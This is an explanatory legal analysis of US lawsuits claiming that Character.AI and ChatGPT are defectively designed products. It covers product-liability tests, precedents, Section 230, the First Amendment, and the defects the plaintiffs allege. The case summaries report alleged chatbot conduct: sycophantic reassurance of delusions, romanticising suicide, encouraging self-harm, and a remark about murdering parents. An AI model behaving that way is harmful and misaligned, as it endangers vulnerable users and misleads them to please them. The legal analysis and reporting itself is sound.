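# How chatbot-harm plaintiffs argue that AI systems are defectively designed products

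## The lawsuits, the lawyers and the law on defective products

Since October 2024, families and users have sued the makers of two chatbots, Character.AI and ChatGPT, over suicides, self-harm and delusions that they attribute to conversations with the software. Character.AI, made by the start-up Character Technologies, lets people talk with simulated characters. ChatGPT, made by OpenAI, is a general-purpose assistant. The plaintiffs are trying to prove that each chatbot is a product, that its design was defective or its warnings inadequate, and that the defect contributed to the harm.

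Product law attracts plaintiffs partly because it is hard on manufacturers. A company that sells a defective product can owe damages even if it took every reasonable precaution. In a presentation on chatbot liability, George Mason University (2026) described product liability rules as well developed and, in some people's view, "highly punitive". Plaintiffs also sue over a chatbot's design rather than its words to try to avoid the First Amendment, which protects speech, and Section 230, the US statute that bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that others supplied. This approach may fail because courts have typically viewed software as a service, as *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) points out, and strict product liability does not generally extend to services.

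### The legal tests

Strict product liability makes a maker or seller liable for harm from a defective product without proof that it was careless, so the jury examines the product itself. In a negligence claim, the jury examines the company's conduct, because liability depends on whether the company caused harm by failing to take reasonable care where the law imposes a duty of care. The chatbot plaintiffs plead both, which is prudent because negligence applies to services as well as goods, so that claim could survive a ruling that a chatbot is not a product.

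A design defect is a flaw in a product's plan, present in every copy, that makes the product unreasonably dangerous. A single bottle that leaves the factory cracked has a manufacturing defect instead. Failure to warn is the claim that a product was defective, or its seller careless, because nobody told users about a known or knowable risk. This claim can succeed even if the design claim fails.

States differ on how to decide whether a design is unreasonably dangerous. California offers two alternative tests, which its Supreme Court set out in *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978). Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary user would expect in a foreseeable use. Under the risk-benefit test, a design is defective if its dangers outweigh its benefits. To decide this, jurors consider how serious and how likely the danger was, whether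 a safer design was feasible, what it would have cost, and whether it would have made the product worse in other ways.

*Barker* also shifted the burden of proof. Once the plaintiff has shown that the design caused the injury, the maker must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The court reasoned that the maker holds most of the technical evidence. This is a considerable advantage for someone suing an AI company, because the company would have to justify its engineering choices to a jury. But the plaintiff must first show causation, which is difficult when the injury is a suicide.

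The same court narrowed the consumer-expectations test in *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), in which a driver blamed her car's design for ankle injuries she suffered in a collision. Jurors may use the test only where everyday experience of the product lets them say that it fell below a minimum standard of safety, whatever experts think of the design. Where the dispute depends on technical trade-offs, they must weigh risks and benefits instead. The parents in *Raine*, the first death case against OpenAI, plead that ChatGPT failed to perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect. *Soule* leaves room to argue about whether that test applies. Most people probably expect a homework assistant never to encourage a child to die, but how a language model should track signs of distress across months of conversation looks much more like an engineering question.

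In the asbestos case *Aubin v. Union Carbide* (2015), Florida's Supreme Court kept the consumer-expectations test and refused to make plaintiffs prove that a reasonable alternative design existed, although either side may offer evidence of one. A Texas statute does require plaintiffs to prove a safer alternative design. They must show that it would in reasonable probability have prevented the injury or significantly reduced the risk of it, without substantially impairing the product's usefulness, and that it was technologically and economically feasible when the product left the maker's control. A Texas family suing over a chatbot therefore has to present a workable, safer design, at least on paper, whereas in California the maker has to defend the design it sold.

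### The people who sued

Megan Garcia filed the first case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in a federal court in Florida in October 2024. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide that February. According to Dawn, she alleged that he had become emotionally dependent on a chatbot modelled on a *Game of Thrones* character. She also sued the company's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google. Google had rehired both men in August 2024 and licensed some of the start-up's technology in a deal worth $2.7 billion (Nolan, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*).

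In December 2024, two Texas families filed *A.F. v. Character Technologies* in federal court in Marshall, Texas. One of the children was 17. According to Nolan's summary of what appears to be this case, the chatbot allegedly encouraged self-harm and suggested that murdering one's parents was a reasonable way to retaliate for limits on screen time.

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco Superior Court on 26 August 2025. Their son Adam had died by suicide at 16, and they allege that ChatGPT acted as a "suicide coach". OpenAI denies that its product was responsible for his death.

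Plaintiffs filed seven more suits against OpenAI and Altman in California state courts on 6 November 2025. Four concern deaths by suicide and three were brought by survivors, according to Tech Justice Law Project (2025), one of the organisations behind the suits.

| Case | Person harmed | Home | Court | Who sued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Shamblin* | Zane Shamblin, 23 (died) | Texas | Los Angeles | Parents |
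| *Lacey* | Amaurie Lacey, 17 (died) | Georgia | San Francisco | Father |
| *Enneking* | Joshua Enneking, 26 (died) | Florida | San Francisco | Mother |
| *Fox* | Joe Ceccanti, 48 (died) | Oregon | Los Angeles | Wife |
| *Irwin* | Jacob Irwin, 30 | Wisconsin | San Francisco | Himself |
| *Madden* | Hannah Madden, 32 | North Carolina | Los Angeles | Herself |
| *Brooks* | Allan Brooks, 48 | Ontario, Canada | Los Angeles | Himself |

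Their lawyers' account of the allegations (Social Media Victims Law Center, 2025) begins each case with an ordinary use of ChatGPT. Shamblin, a graduate student, started using it as a study aid in 2023. His parents say that its replies grew intimate after OpenAI released a new model, GPT-4o, in May 2024, and that in a final conversation of about four hours it romanticised his despair and did not urge him to get help. Lacey used it for schoolwork and began to confide in it about his depression. His father alleges that it answered questions about suicide without alerting anyone. Enneking asked it what would cause OpenAI to report a chat to the authorities. His mother alleges that it told him such reports were rare and usually required imminent plans, so he described his plans, and no help came.

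Ceccanti used ChatGPT to help him and his wife build a nature-based sanctuary in Oregon. She alleges that the chatbot began answering as a sentient being called "SEL" and fed delusions that cut him off from other people. He stopped using ChatGPT, spent time in hospital after a psychiatric break, and later started using it again.

The survivors describe delusions and the resulting harm. Irwin alleges that ChatGPT praised his theories of faster-than-light travel as groundbreaking; by May 2025 he needed inpatient care for mania and psychosis. Madden, who had used ChatGPT for writing and translation, alleges that it spoke as divine beings and encouraged her to leave her job. She later faced bankruptcy and eviction. Brooks came to believe that he had discovered mathematics that could break advanced security systems. He says he asked ChatGPT more than 50 times whether this was true, and it reassured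 him every time. He claims damage to his reputation and income.

None of the seven lived in California, OpenAI's home state. Suing there lets the plaintiffs invoke the *Barker* burden shift, and it may spare Shamblin's parents from having to prove that a safer alternative design existed, as Texas law requires. OpenAI could still argue that the law of each person's home state should govern.

All seven suits, and *Raine*, allege strict product liability and negligence, each for both design and warnings, along with unfair business practices. The four November suits over deaths also allege negligence per se, which treats breaking a safety statute as carelessness. They rely on California's ban on deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide, and *Shamblin* also invokes the manslaughter statute.

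### The lawyers and what they want

Two organisations brought *Garcia* and the seven November suits. The Social Media Victims Law Center, a Seattle firm founded by Matthew Bergman, began in 2021 with claims against social media companies. Those claims targeted the features that kept children on an app, such as endless feeds and weak parental controls, rather than the posts themselves. *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) describes the chatbot cases as the same strategy with fewer defences open to the companies. The firm's partner is the Tech Justice Law Project (now Tech Justice Law), a litigation and advocacy group that Meetali Jain directs. In a petition attached to San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), the two organisations wrote that they aim to apply "traditional product liability concepts" to technology companies.

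Bergman says he pleads defects because the harm came from choices made by people at the company. He told reporters in late 2026 that the suits concern "deliberate design decisions that these platforms have made to prioritize emotional intimacy over safety". But his public statements sometimes go beyond design. When the two groups sued in October 2026 over the death of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, Bergman complained in a release from Tech Justice Law (2026) of "discussions far beyond his age and maturity". That is at least partly an objection to the subject of the conversation, which a defendant will want to emphasize.

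Jain puts the case in similar terms. In the November 2025 announcement, she called ChatGPT "a product designed by people to manipulate and distort reality". She also said that the time for OpenAI to regulate itself was over, and asked for regulation so that there would be "a cost to launching products to market before ensuring they are safe". Her organisation, Tech Justice Law, lists drawing government attention to harmful chatbots among its achievements. The suits are therefore partly a public campaign for the group, and its press releases, which present allegations as established facts, should be read as campaign material.

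The plaintiffs seek court orders as well as damages. The Raines asked the court to make OpenAI verify users' ages, give parents controls, automatically end conversations that turn to self-harm, and submit to audits by an independent monitor. The families in *A.F.* wanted Character.AI taken offline until the company had fixed the alleged defects. The unfair-business-practice claims in the California suits serve the same purpose, because the state's statute lets private plaintiffs win an injunction or recover money the defendant took, but not damages.

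In October 2025, without a court order, Character.AI announced a ban on open-ended chats for users under 18 and a new system for checking ages. The lawsuits were one of several sources of pressure. The Federal Trade Commission was also investigating how chatbots affect children.

A third firm, Edelson PC, prepared *Raine* with the Tech Justice Law Project, which had left the case by November 2025. Edelson now represents the family alone, and the split soon showed in a dispute over how to run the California litigation.

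### How the Character.AI cases ended

In May 2025 the judge in *Garcia* let product claims go forward despite an early challenge, but the case never reached a jury. On 7 January 2026 the parties told the court that they had a "mediated settlement in principle to resolve all claims between them". The court dismissed the case and, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), gave them 90 days to finalise the deal or reopen the case for good cause. ABC 17 News reported that the defendants also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas. Nobody disclosed the terms, and the filings contain no admission of liability. About a week later Character.AI and Bergman's firm issued a joint statement promising to keep working together on youth safety.

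By then, the parties in *A.F.* had spent much of the case fighting over arbitration, a private process that many apps' terms of service require for disputes. Judge Roy Payne sent the claims to arbitration in April 2025 in a brief order that gave no written explanation, according to MLex's *US judge grants Character, Google requests to arbitrate chatbot safety claims* (2025). The arbitrator then found that one family's claims fell outside the arbitration clause. In October, the court let that child's strict-liability and negligence claims resume, according to Mealey's *Judge Lifts Arbitration Stay In Family's Chatbot Negligence Suit* (2025). The January settlements followed within three months, so no court applied the Texas requirement of a safer alternative design to a chatbot in this case.

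### The cases against OpenAI at the end of 2026

With the Character.AI cases settled, most of the argument has moved to San Francisco. In November 2025 the two organisations asked California's courts to coordinate their seven suits with *Raine*, so that one judge would handle the pre-trial work for all eight while each remained a separate case. They argued that all eight involved the same defendants, the same model (GPT-4o) and harm in or after April 2025. They expected to question at least 20 company employees and 15 experts. The request fits the plaintiffs' theory, because if a design defect is present in every copy of the model, they can share the evidence of it, although each must still prove how it harmed a particular person.

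OpenAI supported the request. The Raines and First County Bank opposed it. The bank is suing for the estate of Suzanne Adams, whose son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed her after long conversations with ChatGPT. The judge did not record the parties' reasons, but the Raines had filed first and had the most to lose from waiting, while OpenAI had its own motion pending to pause proceedings.

Judge Stephen Murphy granted coordination on 3 February 2026. The proceeding is called the "ChatGPT Product Liability Cases", or JCCP 5431. His order covers twelve cases: the original eight, First County Bank's, and three newer ones named *DeCruise*, *Jacquez* and *Gray*. He left out a thirteenth, *Knowlton*, because the court had no sign that the plaintiffs had given proper notice of it. Other totals in circulation come from other stages of the process; Mealey's' *California Court Coordinates 10 Product Liability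 Actions Involving ChatGPT* (2026), for instance, refers to an "initial batch of 10" that the state's Judicial Council approved in March. Judge Murphy also froze the cases until a coordination judge took over. That halted any demurrer, the Californian request to end a case early because the facts alleged, even if true, support no legal claim. (The federal equivalent is a motion to dismiss.)

New suits kept coming through 2026, and some of them are of a different kind:

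- In May the parents of Samuel Nelson, a 19-year-old student who died of an accidental overdose, alleged that ChatGPT had acted as a "drug coach", according to Daily Journal's *Parents sue OpenAI, claim ChatGPT encouraged drug use* (2026).
- In June a Canadian mother sued over her daughter's suicide.
- In October the parents of a woman with epilepsy blamed her death on a schedule for reducing her medication that they say ChatGPT designed, as reported in Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*.
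- Also in October, Tech Justice Law and its co-counsel filed four suits in San Francisco, *Habib*, *Hill*, *Works* and *Gates*, and expected them to join the coordinated proceeding.

The overdose and epilepsy cases rest largely on advice that the plaintiffs call wrong or dangerous, so they may be harder to present as cases about design than the suits over emotional dependence.

At a hearing on 24 July, plaintiffs' lawyers told the court that about two dozen suits could soon become 50 or more, according to Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026). Swift expected the litigation to last for years. By 1 December there were 33 suits, all before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). No trial date appears to have been set.

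A related case, *Lyons v. OpenAI*, is proceeding separately in federal court in San Francisco. Soelberg's estate filed it on 29 December 2025, after he had killed his mother and then himself. Its strict liability and negligence claims are much like those in the mother's case. On 13 April 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg refused to halt the case in favour of the state proceedings. According to Daily Journal (2026), he found "substantial doubt" that those proceedings would resolve everything in the federal case. A federal judge and a state judge may therefore each have to decide whether ChatGPT is a product, and they could disagree.

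Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued in June, alleging mainly that the company made unfounded claims about safety (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). In the private suits before Judge Schulman, a central dispute is still whether product law applies at all, because OpenAI maintains that ChatGPT is a service.

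## Whether a chatbot is a product: separating its design from its words

The main precedent against the plaintiffs is *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), decided by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. Two people used *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide which wild mushrooms were safe to eat, and became so ill that both needed liver transplants. They sued the American publisher, which had bought finished copies from a British firm and had neither written nor edited the text. The court ruled for the publisher.

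The court distinguished a book's paper and print, which may be a product, from the ideas it expresses, which are not. The judges reasoned that product law developed around tangible goods, and that strict liability for ideas would discourage people from sharing them, because even a careful author would have to pay for a mistake. The negligence claim failed too, because a publisher has no duty to check that its books are accurate.

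The plaintiffs had a good counterexample in aeronautical charts, which several courts had held to be products even though pilots read them for information, just as foragers read guidebooks. The Ninth Circuit answered that a chart is a technical tool, like a compass, while the encyclopedia was more like a book about how to use a compass. It added that software that fails to produce its intended result might also count as a product. That remark was an aside and isn't binding, but chatbot plaintiffs can quote it when defendants cite the case, which is otherwise the most damaging to their argument.

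Whether ChatGPT looks more like the chart or the guidebook probably depends on the complaint. The suits over the student's overdose and the epilepsy patient's medication schedule closely resemble *Winter* because someone allegedly trusted wrong information about what was safe to take. Plaintiffs who allege emotional dependence can say more about how the software behaved over months.

Another federal appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, reached similar results in cases about violence and suicide. In *Watters v. TSR* (1990), a mother blamed the game *Dungeons & Dragons* for her son's suicide, and the court declined to extend strict liability to "words or pictures". In *James v. Meow Media* (2002), families blamed video games, a film and internet material for a school shooting. The court held that the ideas this media conveyed were not products.

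### The way round *Winter*

The chatbot plaintiffs can accept these rulings and still sue over the software. They argue that the company, not a user or outside author, decided how its app would behave. On this account, the harmful words result from a bad design, much as a crash results from bad brakes. The plaintiffs' lawyers choose their vocabulary to match this argument. *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), for example, seeks safeguards against "design-based harms".

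Judges had accepted versions of this argument before anyone made it in a chatbot case. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida cited several of those rulings when she allowed Megan Garcia's product claims to proceed.

In *Brookes v. Lyft* (2022), a man hit by a Lyft driver alleged that the company's app had distracted the driver. A Florida trial court held that the app was a product because the claim arose from a defect in the app, not from any idea it expressed. In *T.V. v. Grindr* (2024), the plaintiff faulted a dating app for lacking age detection and showing the nearest users first. In a recommendation to the district judge, a magistrate judge treated these as the company's design choices, separate from anything users wrote to each other. The recommendation carries limited weight because Grindr objected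 to it and the parties ended the case before the district judge adopted it.

Neither case involved harmful text generated by the defendant's own software. The Lyft app's text hurt no one, and Grindr's users wrote their own messages. Both rulings help show that an app can be a product, but not how to treat an app whose main output is language.

The most detailed precedent comes from the federal litigation over teenagers' use of social media. In an *Order granting and denying in part* of November 2023, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers considered each alleged defect separately instead of deciding whether a whole platform was a product. She asked whether each defect was more like a feature of a physical good or more like an idea. Missing age checks and weak parental controls fell into the first group, and physical goods also have locks to keep children out.

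She also tested the features against Section 230 and the First Amendment, which ruled out some of the claims. Section 230 barred the claim about endless feeds because the feeds consisted of other people's posts. The First Amendment barred a claim about the timing of notifications that the companies wrote themselves. A chatbot company can use the second ruling to argue that if a court cannot penalise a platform for how often it sends its own messages, it cannot penalise a chatbot for the tone of its replies.

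### What Judge Conway decided in *Garcia*

Judge Conway found allegations about both content and design in Garcia's complaint. The content allegations concerned sexual conversations between her son and some of the characters, and the characters' remarks about suicide. Garcia's design allegations were that the app did not confirm users' ages, had no adequate way to report problems, gave its characters human mannerisms and did not let users exclude indecent material.

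She held that Character.AI is a product "so far as Plaintiff's claims arise from defects in the Character A.I. app", but not so far as they arise from ideas or expressions within the app. She acknowledged that the conversations themselves may have harmed Sewell Setzer, but said they were "only possible because of the alleged design defects".

That last step is the weakest part of the reasoning. Almost any harmful message is possible only because somebody built the means of delivering it, and the families in *James* could have made the same argument about a website that let a teenager in. To keep the exception from making *Winter* meaningless, a court would need to require a closer connection between a particular feature and the injury. It might ask whether the same conversation would have done the same harm without the simulated stammering and typing.

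The defendants also argued that the First Amendment barred every claim. Judge Conway agreed that Character Technologies could rely on its users' right to receive speech, just as a beer seller had once been allowed to assert the rights of young men who wanted to buy beer. But the company still had to show that the chatbot's output was speech. It compared its characters with those in video games, which the Supreme Court has protected, and with people on social media. She replied that the company had to explain how they were alike. Video games communicate ideas through plot, dialogue and music, and the company had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM" do the same.

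Judge Conway drew on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's separate opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about how social media companies moderate posts. Barrett wrote that a person who programs an algorithm to remove posts supporting some view has made an expressive choice. She was less sure about a company that leaves the choice to a language model, because perhaps no human has decided to express anything. Conway thought Character.AI looked more like the second situation, and she was "not prepared" to hold that its output was speech "at this stage".

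Supporters of the suits have sometimes overstated the order. The judge postponed the speech question and attached a condition to her product ruling, but Tech Policy Press' *May 2025 Tech Litigation Roundup* (2025) reported that she had placed the chatbot outside the First Amendment's protection and ruled that the platform is a product. She also had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true, so she made no finding that any feature was defective. The case then settled, so no appeals court will review her reasoning, and other courts are free to disagree with it.

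### The objection that a chatbot's design is its words

Eric Goldman, a law professor who has long criticised design-based suits against internet companies, thinks the distinction is "completely nonsensical". In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, he argues that nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does, so defects cannot be separated from expression. He adds that design is itself part of a developer's expression. He is also scathing about Judge Conway's doubts about whether chatbot output is speech, arguing that words strung together are speech by definition and that the only real question is who is speaking.

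Goldman makes the same complaint about the social media cases, but it is stronger in chatbot cases. A feed would still be endless if every post in it were different. A language model's function is to produce words, and sycophancy, its tendency to agree with and flatter users regardless of what they say, exists only as a pattern in those words, so a plaintiff has to prove it by reading the conversations to the jury. Charbel Habib, whose son's death is the subject of one of the October 2026 suits, told KQED that "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three of his son's sessions with ChatGPT (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, 2026). That may be good evidence of a model fixating on a theme, but it is also an objection to the philosophical content of the conversations.

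The companies make this argument in different ways. Character.AI argued that all of Garcia's claims sought to punish speech that its users had a right to receive. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech group, likewise maintains that words do not lose constitutional protection because someone used AI to produce them. In three suits over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI told a federal court that chatbots are not liable for the criminal use of factual information, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. A widow suing after the shooting responds that the First Amendment does not shield the company's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

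The plaintiffs' best reply is that reducing sycophancy does not suppress any particular idea, because a sycophantic model agrees with a physicist and a flat-earther alike. The company also controls sycophancy through training. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become too flattering, which suggests that engineers can treat the trait as a fault and fix it. And if Barrett's doubts are sound, no one at OpenAI chose to express the agreement a given user received.

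A recent social media ruling gives this reply some support. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing features that harmed a young user. Meta then argued that *Moody* protected it. According to Boies Schiller Flexner's *What the Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow for AI Tort Litigation*, the trial court answered that *Moody* did not address harm caused by a platform's design features rather than its content. Meta expects to win on appeal. Even if it loses, a chatbot's tone is harder to separate from its content than an endless feed is.

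The distinction works much better for some features than for others, as a comparison of missing age checks with a validating tone shows.

**Age checks.** A jury can determine whether an app checks users' ages without reading any of the chatbot's replies. Adding a check does not change what the chatbot can say to adults. Goldman objects that the First Amendment bars the government from requiring age checks online, so their absence can never be a defect. However, a month after Judge Conway's order, the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring them on websites with a large share of sexual material harmful to minors. That decision does not cover general-purpose chatbots, but it makes a blanket objection much harder to sustain. The claim's main limitation is that it helps few of the plaintiffs suing OpenAI. Of the seven people in the November 2025 suits, only Amaurie Lacey was under 18.

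A claim about a chatbot's validating tone is hard to separate from a claim about its words, because the evidence is what the model said and the remedy is for it to say something else. Plaintiffs can argue that the tone is a setting, since it comes from training and applies across topics. But writers have a tone too, and few courts would let a reader sue a novelist for being too warm. The claim looks most like a design claim when the plaintiff can show that the model agreed with everything, including flat contradictions, and that the company had a less agreeable version available, and least like one when the whole case rests on a few terrible sentences.

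A judge who follows the 2023 approach could therefore allow the age-check claim and dismiss the claim about tone, or allow both and tell the jury what it may consider. Judge Conway treated a chatbot's human mannerisms as part of its design, which is encouraging for plaintiffs, but she did not have to rule on sycophancy.

### Product or service

Even if the plaintiffs can separate design from words, OpenAI has another argument against strict liability. In its filings, it describes ChatGPT as a software-based service, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Users send messages to the company's computers and receive replies composed for them, rather than taking home a copy of the model, so using ChatGPT looks a little like consulting an adviser.

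The plaintiffs can answer that the company makes one model and distributes access to it on a vast scale, so a flaw reaches every user, as it would with a car. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a widely used summary of American tort law, defines a product as tangible property sold for use or consumption. It also includes things such as electricity when their distribution and use are similar enough to those of tangible property. Garcia argued that Character.AI has aspects of both a service and a product. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) suggests that courts are moving in this direction, asking whether a particular feature works like a product component instead of whether software in general is a product.

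California, where most of the cases now are, has not settled the question. In *Jacobs v. Meta* (2023), a trial judge held that Facebook was more like a service because it connects its users. That reasoning fits ChatGPT poorly, since a chatbot user is talking to the company's own software. The judge also did not consider whether individual features might be products. In October 2023 another state judge, Carolyn Kuhl, dismissed the product claims in the coordinated social media cases but allowed negligence to proceed, according to her later *Court's Ruling re Defendants' Motion to Strike* (2024). A few weeks after that dismissal, a San Diego judge took a view more favorable to plaintiffs in a tentative ruling, *Argast vs Uber Technologies Inc* (2023). The plaintiffs had alleged that Uber's app was a product, and she thought the allegation was enough to survive a demurrer, though they would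 have to prove it later. She also noted that a trial court's written ruling "has no precedential value", so Judge Ethan Schulman can choose among these approaches in the ChatGPT cases.

The choice matters less than it might seem. The Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for negligence, as SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* points out, and awarded $6 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Social Media Jury Verdicts Ignite Internet Free Speech Debates* (2026). But plaintiffs who relied on negligence instead in suing OpenAI would lose *Barker*'s burden shift, and the First Amendment could still defeat their claim as easily as a strict-liability one.

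Federal judges have not yet filled this gap. When Judge Seeborg let *Lyons* proceed, he did not decide whether ChatGPT is a product. In the Florida State University suits, OpenAI has asked a court to rule that it is not. Those suits concern help with planning an attack, so a ruling for OpenAI might rest on the company's argument about factual information and have little bearing on claims about emotional dependence.

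Congress could settle by statute whether a chatbot is a product or a service. In autumn 2025 Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would classify AI systems as products. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* reported that the bill would also let victims of chatbot harms sue developers. Such a law would make *Winter*'s concern with tangible goods largely irrelevant, but it could not remove the First Amendment defence, because a statute cannot override the Constitution. For now, OpenAI can cite the bill as a sign that existing law does not cover chatbots, although courts tend to give unpassed bills little weight.

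### Why Section 230 fits poorly

Section 230 protects a company only when someone else provided the information, and a provider is anyone responsible even "in part" for creating or developing it. The statute covers Facebook when a user writes a defamatory post, but it is much harder to apply to ChatGPT because OpenAI's own model composes the reply. Reason quoted Chris Cox, the former congressman who co-wrote the law, as saying in 2023 that "Section 230 will not be a defense" when ChatGPT creates unlawful content.

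OpenAI still cited Section 230 among its defences in its November 2025 response in *Raine*, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Disputes Liability in Teen Suicide Case*. Judge Conway's order offers no guidance on this defence because she did not address the statute, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Order Can’t Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability*.

A company might argue that a chatbot only rearranges what other people wrote in its training data. Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* rejects this "remix" defence, arguing that a generative model is valuable because it produces new text. A company could also point out that the user wrote the prompts. That might help where a chatbot only repeats a user's words, but Brooks's prompts did not supply the reassurance he says he received more than 50 times.

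A stranger theory is that the chatbot itself is the other "provider", separate from the company that built it. The law professor Eugene Volokh has warned that immunity for AI output would leave a defamed person with nobody to sue. A bereaved family would also have nobody to sue, which is a good reason to doubt that a court would accept the theory.

The nearest rulings concern other uses of generative AI and depend mostly on who created the material. In *Ryan v. X Corp.* (2024), a federal court in California held that a platform kept its Section 230 protection when it used AI to moderate users' posts, according to Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts*. In March 2026, in *Bouck v. Meta*, the same court refused Meta that protection at an early stage because its AI tools had allegedly helped to write scam advertisements. According to Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, the court reasoned that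 where the tool chose text or images with only "inspiration from the scammers", the result could be Meta's own creation, a conclusion they call unprecedented. Meta eventually won because federal securities law overrode the claims, according to Goldman's *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), so *Bouck* is useful to plaintiffs mainly for its reasoning. That reasoning is easier to apply to a chatbot's replies than to those advertisements, because no third party supplies a draft of the replies.

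Section 230 is also in tension with the companies' First Amendment defence. To get immunity, they have to say that the words came from someone else, but their free speech claim would be strongest if the words were their own. Goldman suspects that this is why the *Garcia* defendants relied on listeners' rights, which let them avoid saying who was speaking. The plaintiffs have a similar difficulty, because they need to show that OpenAI created the words under Section 230 and then persuade the same judge that OpenAI was not speaking.

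## What the complaints call defective and what warnings they say were missing

Plaintiffs have to name the features they say made a chatbot dangerous, and their list has grown since 2024. The early suits concerned children who used a role-play app. Many later suits concern adults who used a general assistant for work.

### From role-play to everyday use

Megan Garcia based her case on the claim that Character.AI made its characters seem human to hook children. In her September 2025 Senate testimony, Garcia (2025) also blamed sycophancy, long conversations and a memory that captures "a psychiatric profile of our kids". By then her list of alleged defects was similar to the one in *Raine*, filed three weeks earlier.

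The two Texas families in *A.F. v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2024) sued for strict liability, negligence and deceptive trade practices, and also claimed harm to family life. According to Bloomberg Law's *Autistic Teen's Family Says AI Bots Promoted Self-Harm, Murder* (2024), they alleged that the app "undermines parental authority" and isolates children from their families. The 17-year-old, J.F., allegedly came to believe that his family did not love him. In *Testimony of A.F.* (2025), A.F. told senators that she had sued over danger to her son's health and to "that of our family". Because the chatbot allegedly made a remark about murdering parents, the adults could present themselves as potential victims too.

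The families called these replies manipulation by design, not "hallucinations", the usual term for a model making things up (Michigan Public, 2024). They needed to make that distinction because a random error is harder to blame on a product's design. Several characters allegedly encouraged J.F. to harm himself (Tech Justice Law, 2024), which helps the families' case because it suggests a problem with the underlying model more than with one badly written character. Their complaint that the app denigrated the children's religious faith is much closer to an objection to ideas than to design.

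In *Raine*, Adam's parents extended the theory to a general-purpose assistant. OpenAI had not sold ChatGPT to him as a companion, so his parents have to explain how a homework tool became one. The November 2025 suits extended the theory further, to adults and to delusions. According to Fortune (2025), the plaintiffs claim that OpenAI released GPT-4o despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic and psychologically manipulative".

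Plaintiffs in cases about adult users cannot blame missing parental controls, so several compare the user's experience before and after an alleged change in ChatGPT. In *Brooks v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025), Allan Brooks says that ChatGPT was a useful tool for nearly two years and then changed without warning. Jacob Irwin says much the same in *Irwin v. OpenAI, Inc*. Zane Shamblin's parents also say his decline began with the upgrade to GPT-4o, according to McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025). The comparison is useful because each user serves as his own control, but other things changed in these users' lives too. Irwin, for example, had been through a difficult breakup a few months before his crisis.

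Some of the 2026 suits put more weight on negligence, which is sensible while OpenAI denies that ChatGPT is a product. The mother of Alice Carrier, a 24-year-old web developer in Montreal who died by suicide, filed *Carrier v. OpenAI Foundation* in June. It makes the same seven claims as *Raine*. Michael Lines, a 34-year-old Californian with bipolar disorder, filed *Lines v. OpenAI Foundation* in July. He had come to believe that he was Jesus Christ, and he survived a suicide attempt in March 2025. He alleges that GPT-4o described his experience as possibly a "divine calling".

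Lines adds two negligence claims. One relies on California's bans on practising medicine without a licence and on AI systems that imply a licensed professional is giving the care. The second ban took effect in January 2026, nine months after his suicide attempt, so it is hard to see how OpenAI could have broken it by then. The other claim, negligent undertaking, is against Sam Altman personally. Lines alleges that Altman took over safety work that belonged to other people at OpenAI and did it carelessly.

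The lawyers in *Habib*, filed in October, also emphasise negligence and allege that ChatGPT's safeguards are inadequate for developing minds. In Tech Justice Law's announcement, Mathias Habib's father, Charbel, asked, "So what is the purpose of engaging with children?" His objection is broader than the others because no improvement to the chatbot would resolve it.

### The features they blame

Long passages of the amended complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI, Inc.* reappear almost word for word in *Irwin*, *Carrier* and *Lines*. One paragraph in *Lines* refers to "Sam's death", although the plaintiff is named Michael and is alive. The shared text makes it easy to group the alleged defects.

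| Alleged defect | What the plaintiffs object to | Suits that plead it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropomorphic design | Human mannerisms and declared empathy | *Garcia*, *Raine*, *Irwin*, *Carrier*, *Lines* |
| Sycophancy | Agreement and praise, even in a crisis | *Raine*, *Irwin*, *Carrier*, *Lines* |
| Memory and engagement | Stored personal details; replies that invite another message | *Raine*, *Irwin*, *Carrier*, *Lines* |
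| Failure to stop or escalate | No ended chats and no alert to a human | *Raine*, *Irwin*, *Carrier*, *Lines* |
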